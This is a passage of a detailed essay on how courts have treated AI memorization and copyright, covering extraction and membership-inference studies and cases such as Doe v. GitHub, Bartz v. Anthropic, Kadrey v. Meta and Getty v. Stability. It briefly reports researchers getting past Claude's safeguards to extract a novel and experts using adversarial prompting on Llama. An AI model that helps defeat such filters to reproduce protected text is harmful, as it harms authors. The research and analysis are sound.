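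By this measure the model had memorized 68.5 percent of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, but in practice it would never reproduce most of that text exactly. If a passage has a probability of 10^−21, a system running a thousand prompts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95 percent chance of producing it. With a realistic limit of 100,000 tries per passage, Cooper and colleagues could expect to extract 12.3 percent of the book exactly, or 18.7 percent if they allowed small differences. They now propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and someone could obtain it within a realistic number of tries.

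The 68.5 percent figure is less certain than the Wikipedia results. It depends on a single comparison book, which Brown published 22 years after the original, and the method gives no false-positive rate. But 55.6 percent of the original still exceeds a threshold 100,000 times higher, so a modest mismatch between the two novels would not overturn the finding.

An author's expert could tell a court that a model has memorized two thirds of a novel, the developer's expert could reply that users can extract only an eighth of it, and both could be right. The larger figure is more relevant to whether the model's weights are legally a copy, and the smaller one to how much of the book the public might read without buying it.

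### Membership inference between adversaries

Even if a model does not reproduce an author's book, the author may still want to prove that the developer trained on it. Membership inference is a statistical method that tries to do this. Training makes a model somewhat better at predicting its training texts, so an expert measures how well the model predicts the author's text, often compared with a second model or another benchmark. If the score passes a threshold, the expert infers that the text was in the training data.

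*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a score could serve as evidence if the developer had something to hide. In its scenario, an accuser can query the model, a judge cannot see the training data, and the developer may have reworded texts before training on them. The developer would still have had to copy a text to reword it, but the rewording might hide the copying from this kind of test.

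Researchers further trained a small Llama model on texts from five collections, such as Wikipedia and PubMed, and trained other copies of it on paraphrases of the same texts. They then ran eight membership tests on the models, using the original wording of the texts. They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. For models trained on the original texts, the average for each collection was between 66 and 69 percent. Paraphrasing reduced it to between 56 and 60 percent, and also removing names, numbers and dates brought it close to 50 percent. On a test of what they had learned, the models trained on paraphrases did at least as well on average as those trained on the originals.

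The results were weak even without paraphrasing. With the threshold set so that the tests wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen texts, they caught on average only 4 to 6 percent of the training texts. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio, the measure used for DNA evidence, of about 5. If the other evidence put the probability that the developer had used the book at 50 percent, a positive result would raise it to about 83 percent. That is some help in a civil case, but the ratio is far below the millions that DNA software reports. A negative result would barely change the odds, because the tests miss about 95 percent of the training texts. The best of the eight tests caught 12 to 20 percent before paraphrasing and 3 to 8 percent afterwards.

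These conditions favoured the accuser in one respect. The model was trained on the texts three times in a final round, whereas developers often use each text only once in the main round, where earlier studies found the tests largely ineffective. However, when the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, the tests still scored 70 to 80 percent on the first measure after paraphrasing, clearly better than chance. Ertan and colleagues accept that some signal survives, but they object that the right threshold varies with the model, the type of text and the developer's choices, so a judge has no stable line between a positive and a negative result. They did not test whether a publisher with thousands of articles could combine many weak scores into stronger evidence.

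Their scenario also gives the judge less information than an American court can often get. Nobody has shown that developers paraphrase their training data to avoid detection, and a company that did so on a large scale would probably leave records that the other side could demand in discovery. If the developer has kept the training data, searching it for the book is much more reliable than any membership score. Ertan's team notes that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions about the books it had used, without technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

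## Deciding on the complaint alone: Doe v. GitHub

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit relies on the plaintiffs' description of the system, without extraction tests to consult. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers described a coding assistant as a statistical prediction system, and an appeals court held that their own allegations defeated their main claim.

### Code without its notices

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest host of open-source software. Programmers who write open-source software publish the source code, usually under a licence that lets others reuse it on certain conditions. One of the most common conditions is that every copy must keep the licence, including the author's name and copyright notice. Copilot, a subscription service that GitHub developed with OpenAI, writes blocks of code in response to a programmer's prompts. It uses a version of OpenAI's Codex, a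 language model trained on billions of lines of public code.

In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without its copyright and licence notices. They relied on Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, or distributing copies knowing that someone has removed it. They did not claim that the output infringed their copyright, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief against their position, points out (EFF, 2025). Damages under the act start at $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large for a product with millions of users.

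In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the programmers' other claims in a ruling that Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* calls mixed. He also held that they could not seek damages, because none had identified an instance in which Copilot had reproduced their own code. They amended the complaint to add such examples, describing the output as "essentially verbatim".

This solved one problem but exposed another, because Tigar read Section 1202(b) as requiring an identical copy and the examples contained small changes. The reasoning behind this rule is that somebody probably removed the notice if a text is otherwise identical to the original, whereas a text with other differences may be a new one that never had a notice.

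The programmers amended again and cited research showing that language models memorize more of their training data as they grow. Tigar dismissed the claim for good in June 2024. He noted that, according to the same research, Copilot rarely produced memorized code in ordinary use and mostly did so when given long excerpts close to the training data. That is a fair point about how often users would see copied code, but a weaker reason to end a suit at this stage, because the programmers only had to make it plausible that Copilot produced identical copies, however rarely.

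Requiring identical copies also fits language models badly. Copilot picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt might produce an exact copy of a function one time and a copy with one variable renamed the next. The renamed copy does the same thing when it runs and is nearly as good evidence that the model memorized the original, but under Tigar's rule only the exact copy could violate the act.

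### The Ninth Circuit's "new works"

Tigar allowed an immediate appeal. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, the question was whether Section 1202(b) has an "identicality" requirement. Groups representing authors, book publishers and news organisations supported the programmers because their members' articles and books also carry notices.

The Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, first dealt with standing, the rule that a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered an injury or face a real threat of one. The court held that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, rejecting the companies' argument that the mere possibility of future copying was not enough.

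The volume of Copilot's output makes this conclusion reasonable even if copying is rare. Suppose that one suggestion in 100 million reproduced a plaintiff's code without its notice. If Copilot made 500 million suggestions, the chance of at least one such copy would be above 99 percent. The court had only the examples and an allegation that the problem worsened as the models grew, not figures like these. That is enough for a complaint but would not be enough at trial.

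The programmers lost on the next question. Miller wrote that, on their own allegations, Copilot creates "new works that never contained that information" rather than removing notices from a copy of an existing work. Unlike Tigar's reasoning, this does not depend on how closely the output matches the original. The programmers lost even though they had alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies, so better examples would probably not have saved this version of their claim.

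The technical premise is that Copilot generates new output instead of retrieving and editing a stored file. Nobody had tested this, and no expert had testified. The opinion's description of Copilot comes from the complaint, in which the programmers said that the tool looks for statistical patterns in code and offers the "most statistically likely completion, based on the examples it reviewed in training".

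That describes the process accurately. Copilot generates code one token at a time and does not open the programmer's file and delete the top lines. A notice often appears at the top of a file or in a separate licence file, so even a perfect continuation of a function from the middle of the file would not include it.

Verbatim output from Copilot is a new copy of an old work rather than a new work. Copyright law distinguishes a work, such as a poem, from copies of it, such as the books that print it. If a lecturer writes out a page of a novel from memory and leaves off the novelist's name, the page still copies part of the novelist's work. Similarly, when a model has memorized a passage, the most probable completion may be that passage, and calculating each token from probabilities doesn't make the output original.

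The result may still be right, because the act refers to removing or altering information rather than omitting it, and it would be odd to say that the lecturer had removed the novelist's name from anything. The court could have reached it by saying that Copilot makes new copies that never carried the notices, which would have been accurate for verbatim output. The court did not find that language models do not reproduce their training data, and this wording would have made it harder for developers to quote the decision in later cases as if it had.

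The programmers might have had a stronger argument if they had relied more on memorization. They could have alleged that the model's weights contain a copy of the file, including the notice, and that Copilot outputs part of that copy without the notice. This would at least have identified an existing copy from which something was missing, and the court would have had to address the argument directly. The argument might also have failed, because the companies could have replied that the notice is still in the weights and that Copilot merely left it out of the output.

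EFF's Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision for stopping plaintiffs from turning a narrow provision into a new source of liability. That worry is serious for code that merely resembles earlier code, since programmers often solve the same problem in much the same way and nobody expects them to credit each other. It is less serious for long verbatim passages. In a Stanford Law Review note published before the ruling, Bersh (2026) had proposed holding developers liable only for outputs that exactly match training data, partly on the technical ground that a developer can avoid exact matches, for instance by comparing outputs with the training data before showing them to users. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning seems to rule out even this limited liability.

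The decision binds federal trial courts in California and the other western states in the Ninth Circuit, where many AI developers are based. It does not bind courts in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein had let a publisher's claim against OpenAI over removed notices go forward nine months earlier, as Sookman (2025) explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*. The programmers still have two claims for breach of contract, which the appeal did not cover.

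### The undecided question about training data

At oral argument in February 2026, the programmers' lawyer said that the companies had stripped notices both when they trained the models and when the tools produced code, according to a report quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). The theory about training fits the words of the act much better. Developers usually process text before training on it, and if their software deletes licence headers from copied files, it plainly removes information from existing copies. An expert could determine whether the companies did this by examining the processing code and a sample of the prepared data, without studying the model.

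The Ninth Circuit held that the programmers had forfeited this theory, so it did not decide whether the theory could succeed. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not made it clear enough to the court that they wanted to pursue a theory about inputs. Their lawyers had insisted in the *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) that the programmers had alleged removal from an existing work. Other plaintiffs in the same circuit can still raise the theory, although they will have to plead it carefully. In August 2026 a California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from images used for training, but gave the artist a chance to fix the complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

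It is hard to plead specific facts about a process that only the developer can see. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics lost a similar claim in March 2025 because they had not alleged specifically enough that the company removed notices on purpose, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. They then alleged that Anthropic had trained its Claude models with algorithms that removed the notices, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the GitHub decision against this claim one day after the Ninth Circuit issued it. The decision should help Anthropic less on training than on outputs, because the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to consider the training stage.

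### Compressed copies in Andersen v. Stability AI

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, another judge of the same California trial court allowed a claim based on a much bolder description of a model to proceed. A group of artists sued in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image model. They alleged that the model contained compressed copies of the pictures it was trained on, and therefore itself infringed their copyrights.

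Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint in Andersen v. Stability AI in October 2023. He told the artists to explain what they meant by "compressed copies." If they meant that the model held mathematical instructions for reconstructing the pictures, they had to say so and offer supporting facts.

The artists amended their complaint, and in August 2024 Orrick allowed the claim to proceed. He relied on a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them, and on the artists' references to academic papers reporting that image models sometimes reproduce training pictures. The claim could proceed at this stage even if the model held the pictures only in mathematical form. Stability called any reproduction a glitch, while the artists said it was part of the design, and Orrick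 left that dispute for later.

The chief executive's statement cannot be literally true. If the training set contained five billion images, as the artists alleged, a two-gigabyte file has about three bits for each, which is enough to distinguish only eight pictures. But a model does not have to divide its capacity equally, and it can retain a few pictures in detail and almost nothing specific about the rest. When Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of its most frequently duplicated training images, they recovered near-copies of only about a hundred. The papers therefore made it plausible that the model had memorized some pictures, but gave little reason to think that it had memorized any particular plaintiff's. Orrick could not discount the statement on these grounds, because a defendant's own statement about its product is the kind of fact that makes an allegation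 plausible.

The contrast with *GitHub* is partly due to the law. The artists claimed infringement, which requires a copy, whereas the programmers had to show that copyright notices had been removed. Orrick dismissed the artists' own claims about removed notices in the same order. But how the plaintiffs described the technology also mattered. The artists described a trained model as a store of copies, while the programmers described one as a predictor of likely completions, and neither judge could ask an expert which description was better. The memorization research suggests that both can be true of the same model, depending on the passage or picture.

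More than two years after Orrick's ruling, no court has tested the artists' allegation. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, almost four years after the artists sued. The summary judgment hearing is set for 29 September 2027, and there is no trial date. The copyright claims continue against Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway.

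### Twenty thousand songs and no example

In January 2026, the music publishers filed a second suit against Anthropic, this time also naming its co-founders Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026) summarises their central allegation, that the defendants had used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download books of lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries. The publishers also claimed that Claude's outputs infringed their copyrights and that Anthropic had removed notices.

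On 4 November 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The judge probably did so for the reasons the defendants gave in their motions, which PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) describes. Anthropic argued that the publishers had given no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 works in the suit. Amodei argued that the publishers had alleged no facts about copying he did himself, and they answered that he had directed employees to do it. Anthropic had not asked the judge to dismiss the claim that the company itself torrented the books, so that claim probably survives.

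If the missing examples were the reason, the publishers failed to provide something that the programmers in *GitHub* had provided. Examples should be fairly easy to look for, since anyone can ask Claude for a song, although guardrails may block lyrics that the model has memorized. The publishers could learn more in discovery, but they can't count on discovery about the output claim unless it survives a motion to dismiss. A single example would also be weak evidence about the other 20,516 works.

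Anthropic has also asked the court to dismiss part of a suit by BMG, another music company, including the claim over lyrics produced by newer Claude models. The hearing is on 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). In the same motion, Anthropic cites the GitHub decision to argue against BMG's claim over removed notices.

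## Two summary judgments on book training: Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, both in San Francisco, ruled on the evidence in suits by book authors. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* in *Order on Fair Use* (2025), and two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Both companies had downloaded pirate libraries, and both judges held that training language models on the authors' books was fair use. But Chhabria thought such training would usually be illegal. He ruled for Meta only because the authors had made the wrong arguments and had no evidence for the right one.

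Both judges relied on expert reports, company documents, undisputed facts and, in *Bartz*, assumptions, and neither tested a model. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment in *Bartz*, so Alsup had to resolve factual doubts in the plaintiffs' favour.

| Case | Technical point | Where it came from | Effect on the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | The trained models hold nearly verbatim copies of the books | The authors' claim, which Alsup assumed to be true | None: he treated these copies as part of a transformative use |
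| *Bartz* | Filters keep copied text from Claude's users | The authors' own expert; the authors alleged no infringing output | Helped Anthropic on the first, third and fourth factors |
| *Bartz* | Claude will cause an explosion of competing works | The authors' claim, again assumed | None: Alsup held that copyright does not protect authors from this |
| *Bartz* | Anthropic kept pirated books after deciding not to train on them | Company documents and testimony | Made the library a separate use, which was not fair |
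| *Kadrey* | Llama produces no more than 50 tokens from a plaintiff's book | Experts on both sides | Defeated the claim that people could read the books through Llama |
| *Kadrey* | Training collects statistics on word choice and word order | Meta's own account | Made training unlike reading, but dependent on the authors' expression |
| *Kadrey* | Models improve with more high-quality text | Experts on both sides | Justified copying whole books, but lent support to market dilution |
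| *Kadrey* | Llama 3's release had no visible effect on the plaintiffs' sales | Meta's expert | Decided the fourth factor, since the authors had no contrary data |

### Memorization assumed, filters trusted

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* claimed that Anthropic's models had memorized their books almost word for word. Their expert supported this, and one of their exhibits contained the statement that the models memorize "A LOT, like A LOT". Alsup assumed the claim was true without ruling on whether it was. He could decide the case without a trial on that point because he concluded that Anthropic would win even if the plaintiffs were right.

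Alsup reasoned that any copies inside the model served the training and did not reach the public. Anthropic had placed software between Claude's users and the model that filtered both the users' prompts and the model's answers. He compared this filtering to Google's limits on how much of a book people could see through its book search. If users had received infringing text, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case".

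Much of the argument therefore depended on the filters, although no one had tested for the court whether they could be bypassed. Alsup wrote that they ensured no infringing output ever reached users, but the record established only that the plaintiffs did not claim to have seen any. Within months, researchers got around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. That novel was not among the nine books in the suit, so the result does not contradict the ruling, but it does show that a determined user could get past the filters.

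Alsup's reasoning also depends on Anthropic keeping its weights private, whereas Meta lets the public download Llama. If a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, releasing them distributes that copy, and no filter on the developer's own chatbot can prevent that. Neither judge considered this situation.

### The pirated library

The finding that cost Anthropic the most concerned how it obtained books, not the model's weights. In 2021 and 2022, the company downloaded Books3, at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024, it began buying millions of print books, cutting off their bindings, scanning the pages and throwing away the paper.

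Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned. He refused to excuse the pirated library as a step in training. Company documents described a plan to "store everything forever", and Anthropic had kept books after deciding never to train on them. Where the evidence had gaps, he held them against the company, which had handed over a spreadsheet showing what data went into which models and then taken it back.

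Chhabria disagreed on the law and judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training. The facts also differed, since two Meta employees stated that they knew of no download that the company had not used for training or related experiments. Chhabria might also have ruled against Anthropic over its library, though probably for fewer books.

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies, and Anthropic settled in August 2025. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, so damages for the 482,460 works in the settlement could in theory have reached about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026). The settlement covers far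 fewer works than the seven million downloads because the parties removed duplicates and left out books that lacked a standard identification number or a timely copyright registration, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*.

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) adds that this requirement is subject to duties to preserve evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* states that Anthropic must destroy the files within 30 days after final judgment and then certify in writing that it has done so.

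The settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy any model. One author asked for that, and Martínez-Olguín replied that the request went beyond the settlement. She also quoted Anthropic's statement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on portions of both libraries. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially, but no court has tested this.

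An extraction test could hardly settle it, because Anthropic also bought and scanned print copies of some of the books it had pirated, including the five books in the suit that it had downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi. A passage that Claude recites from one of those five could come from either the pirated copy or the scanned one, and only the training records could show which. The statement also leaves out Books3, which the settlement does not cover.

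Authors keep their claims over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 on. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that the first payments, about 70 percent of what each claimant is due, would go out in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest will follow Anthropic's last instalment, in September 2027. Two law firms have appealed the judge's decision to exclude them from the lawyers' fees (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*). A class member also appealed the settlement terms in August, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

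### Fifty tokens from Llama

Meta had given its Llama models extra training to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. Its expert tested them with what Meta calls adversarial prompting, a method designed to make a model regurgitate its training data. According to Chhabria, the expert could not get any model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60 percent of her tests, using the Llama model most prone to regurgitation. She conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

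Chhabria defined tokens as words and punctuation marks, and in places he referred to 50 tokens as 50 words. Fifty tokens are about 37 words.

The limit of 50 probably comes from the test, not from Llama. The standard extraction test checks a continuation of exactly 50 tokens and then stops. A model that has produced 50 correct tokens in a row will often get the next one right too, so it would be strange if Llama reached 50 in most tests and never went further. If the experts did stop there, they showed that Llama could produce passages at least that long, which does not support Chhabria's statement that Llama "will not produce more than 50 words".

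The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the expert chose her passages. If she had picked them at random, her result would suggest that the model had memorized most of the text, which contradicts her testimony. She more likely picked passages she expected the model to know.

Her concession supports the ruling better than the 50-token figure does. Chhabria compared Llama with Google's book search, which let users see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16 percent of a book. An appeals court had found that the snippets posed no significant threat to sales. If Llama gave users much less than that, it could not replace the books either.

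### The same model, another book

In May 2025, after the parties had finished gathering evidence on these claims, Cooper and colleagues published a study that rebuilt nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B. They reported that the Llama 3 models had memorized about ten times as much of some books as the researchers' worst-case estimate.

The contrast with *Kadrey* comes mainly from the choice of book. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 90.9 percent for *Harry Potter* but only 0.4 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. The model and the method were the same, so neither explains the gap. In a 100,000-word novel, 0.4 percent is about 400 words, which is consistent with experts finding short passages but no significant share of any book.

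How much of a popular book a model has memorized depends heavily on the model's version. Llama 1 65B, released two years before the ruling, had memorized much less of *Harry Potter* than Llama 3.1 70B had. Chhabria did not name the versions that the experts tested. The version makes little difference for *Sandman Slim*, because even Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of it.

The experts' testing method could still matter for the other twelve plaintiffs. Experts who sampled passages might have missed a chapter that the model had memorized, and Meta's extra training might have stopped the model from reproducing text still stored in its weights. Two of the plaintiffs' novels had won Pulitzer Prizes, and models tend to memorize popular books most. Chhabria did not describe the prompts or say how many passages the experts tried, so his opinion cannot rule out memorization that the tests missed.

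Chhabria's finding therefore looks right for Kadrey's novel, plausible for the other plaintiffs' books and badly wrong as a general statement about Llama. J.K. Rowling could sue over the same family of models with nearly the opposite evidence. Meta had proposed that Chhabria decide the thirteen authors' claims before considering a class action, so a win for Meta would bind only those thirteen. Other authors can still sue, but they will need tests of their own books.

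### Whether training is like learning

The authors' side was the first to compare training with human learning. In *Bartz*, the authors argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they were entitled to control that use. Law professors who supported the *Kadrey* authors argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta's purpose was not new.

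Alsup used the comparison with human learning against the authors. He wrote that people have always read books, remembered them and drawn on them to write their own, and that making them pay each time would be "unthinkable". He dismissed the threat of competition for the same reason, saying it was no different from the competition that results from "training schoolchildren to write well".

The best argument for his analogy is that it identifies what copyright does not protect. A reader who buys a novel may use its ideas, techniques and style to write a rival novel without paying the novelist anything more. If a model's outputs copy no protected wording, they use only what a reader could also have used. A million such outputs may hurt novelists more than ten do, but each is still lawful on its own.

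However, schoolchildren do not copy a book to read it, while Anthropic copied each book so many times in training that it said it could not practically estimate the number. A file of weights that contains a novel may also be a copy in the legal sense, unlike a child's memory of the novel, and a company can duplicate that file at will. Alsup's assumption about memorization weakens the comparison further, because no pupil can recite whole libraries and serve millions of customers at once.

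Chhabria called the schoolchildren analogy "inapt" and pointed out that people do not read by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times. He also distinguished Meta from a professor who copies a book for one student, because Meta had built a tool that anyone could use. Both differences helped Meta on the first fair use factor, since they made its purpose unlike a reader's. But the difference in scale counted against Meta on the fourth factor, because one person with such a tool could produce countless competing works in very little time.

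Scale is a good reason to reject Alsup's comparison on the fourth factor, which concerns what would happen to the market if everyone did what the defendant did. If writing a passable spy novel takes an afternoon instead of a year, fewer people may be able to earn a living from spy novels, even if nobody copies a sentence. The way a model trains is a much weaker reason, because a machine that learned exactly as people do but wrote as fast as a model would have the same effect on sales.

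The strongest objection to Chhabria's view is that copyright has never protected authors from competitors who copy nothing protected. Meta and the law professors supporting it argued this, and Chhabria acknowledged that the legal scholar Matthew Sag had taken the same position. Chhabria answered that the earlier cases involved one rival work at a time, or tools that could only show people the original. That explains why the issue had not mattered before, but it does not establish that Congress meant copyright to cover such competition. Alsup's analogy is persuasive about what a model's outputs take from a book, but not about what they might do to its sales. An appeals court will have to decide whether that effect on sales counts, and *Bartz* settled before one could.

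### Market dilution without evidence

Chhabria identified three ways training might harm the market for a book. The model could reproduce the book, the author could lose licence fees, or people could use the model to flood the market with similar books. The authors argued the first two. Chhabria rejected the first because of the experts' tests, and the second because he held, like Alsup, that authors have no right to the licence fees.

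The third is market dilution. The plaintiffs had left it out of both their complaint and their motion for summary judgment. The Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) reports that Chhabria raised it himself and asked about it repeatedly at the hearing. He expected the effect to vary by author and type of work. Readers would still want Agatha Christie, but large numbers of AI-generated mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. He thought news articles, gardening guides and typical romance novels were more vulnerable than memoirs.

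All the authors had was a short passage in an expert's report that cited articles about AI-generated books on Amazon. Chhabria listed what this left open:

- whether Llama could write such books, as opposed to some other model
- whether they competed with these plaintiffs' books in particular
- how many sales they took, if any
- how much worse the threat was because Meta had trained on copyrighted books

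The last of these is the hardest to answer. Sales figures alone cannot isolate the effect of Meta's copying, because a model trained only on books out of copyright might also flood the market. An expert would need two models that differ only in whether their training data included copyrighted books, and a way to compare sales of the books each one generates. Training a second Llama for this would be very expensive, although smaller models might give a rough estimate. A court has since excluded one expert's attempt at a dilution study.

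Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books soon afterwards. This is weak evidence about the long run, since large numbers of competing books would take time to build up and Llama was only one of many models in use. But the plaintiffs offered no figures to rebut it. Although Meta had the burden of proving fair use, Chhabria held that its evidence was enough against mere speculation. In *Ross*, by contrast, Judge Bibas ruled against the developer because it had not disproved harm to a potential market.

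Chhabria wrote that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality". Alsup had assumed that training would lead to a flood of competing works and held that this made no legal difference. A dilution study would therefore not have helped the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, but it could have won the *Kadrey* plaintiffs a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) describes Chhabria's prediction that dilution will make most such training illegal as dicta, remarks that were not needed for the decision and do not bind other courts. Later plaintiffs could still learn from those remarks what evidence to collect.

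The *Kadrey* suit continues over Meta's use of BitTorrent to download the pirate libraries. By default, BitTorrent also uploads pieces of a file to other users. A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent uploading after a download finished, but apparently not during it. In March 2026 the court let the plaintiffs add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement through this uploading, and the two sides were still fighting over evidence in July, according to the National Law Review.

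## Is a trained model a copy? Getty Images v. Stability AI and GEMA v. OpenAI

Judge Alsup did not have to decide whether Claude's weights contained the authors' books, because he thought Anthropic would win either way. In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a trained model is itself a copy of works in its training data. On 4 November, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. A week later, the Munich Regional Court held that two of OpenAI's language models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. The rulings are less contradictory than they look, because Getty had conceded that Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its photographs, while GEMA, the claimant in Munich, set out to prove that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics.

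### What remained of Getty's case

Getty licenses photographs and shows them on its websites under a watermark, which customers remove by paying. It sued Stability AI in January 2023. Stability admitted that it had used at least some images from Getty's websites in training, yet by the end of the trial in June 2025 Getty had abandoned most of its case. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) gives the reasons:

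- **Training:** Getty had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. Stability said it had used Amazon servers abroad.
- **Outputs:** Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing pictures, so Getty had already obtained most of what it could have won.
- **Database rights:** this claim depended on the other two.

The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, dismissed these claims in December. In her ruling on the order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court, 2025), she had the order record the circumstances of the dismissal so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided the claims on their merits. The case is therefore no authority on whether training a model in Britain is lawful.

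Getty kept a trade mark claim over the watermarks and a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes it unlawful to import or distribute in the course of business an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Section 27(3) extends that term to an imported article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the file of weights was such an article. Stability had copied photographs onto servers to train the model, so making the weights in the United Kingdom would have involved infringement. Getty did not claim that the weights contained any photographs, and its theory did not require them to.

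### What the experts said about the weights

Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, gave evidence for Getty. Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg, known for creating a type of network that Stable Diffusion uses, gave evidence for Stability. They agreed on nearly everything and, at the judge's request, wrote a joint primer on the technology.

Brox argued that the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion are too small to store all the images in LAION-5B, the collection from which Stability drew its training images. The collection takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights take up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less.

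As in *Andersen*, the size of the file does not rule out storing some of the images. The experts agreed that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and still memorize individual images, mainly ones that appear many times in the training data. They also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures nearly identical to training images.

The judge set out this evidence, but Getty had not alleged that the model had memorized any particular photograph, and she found no evidence that it had. Her statement that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" was therefore based on Getty's concession and on general evidence about such models. Nobody had tested the model for each of Getty's millions of photographs. Getty had once given examples of allegedly infringing pictures, but after it dropped the outputs claim, she had no reason to decide whether any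 of them was a memorized photograph.

### Why the model was not an infringing copy

Stability first argued that an "article" must be a physical object, which would exclude a downloaded file. The judge disagreed because, under section 17 of the act, copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but English courts normally read statutes to cover later technology, and she thought the words were broad enough to include cloud storage. Otherwise authors would have no protection against people who deal in purely electronic copies.

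The parties then disagreed about whether an article has to be a copy to count as an "infringing copy". Getty pointed out that section 27 defines the term by how an article was made, not by what it contains. It relied on *Sony v. Ball* (2004), in which a memory chip that held a game's data for a fraction of a second counted as an infringing copy. The judge thought that case supported the opposite conclusion, because the chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data. During Stable Diffusion's training, the software used photographs held in storage and in the processors' memory to adjust the weights, but the weights themselves never held a photograph. She concluded that an article that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy.

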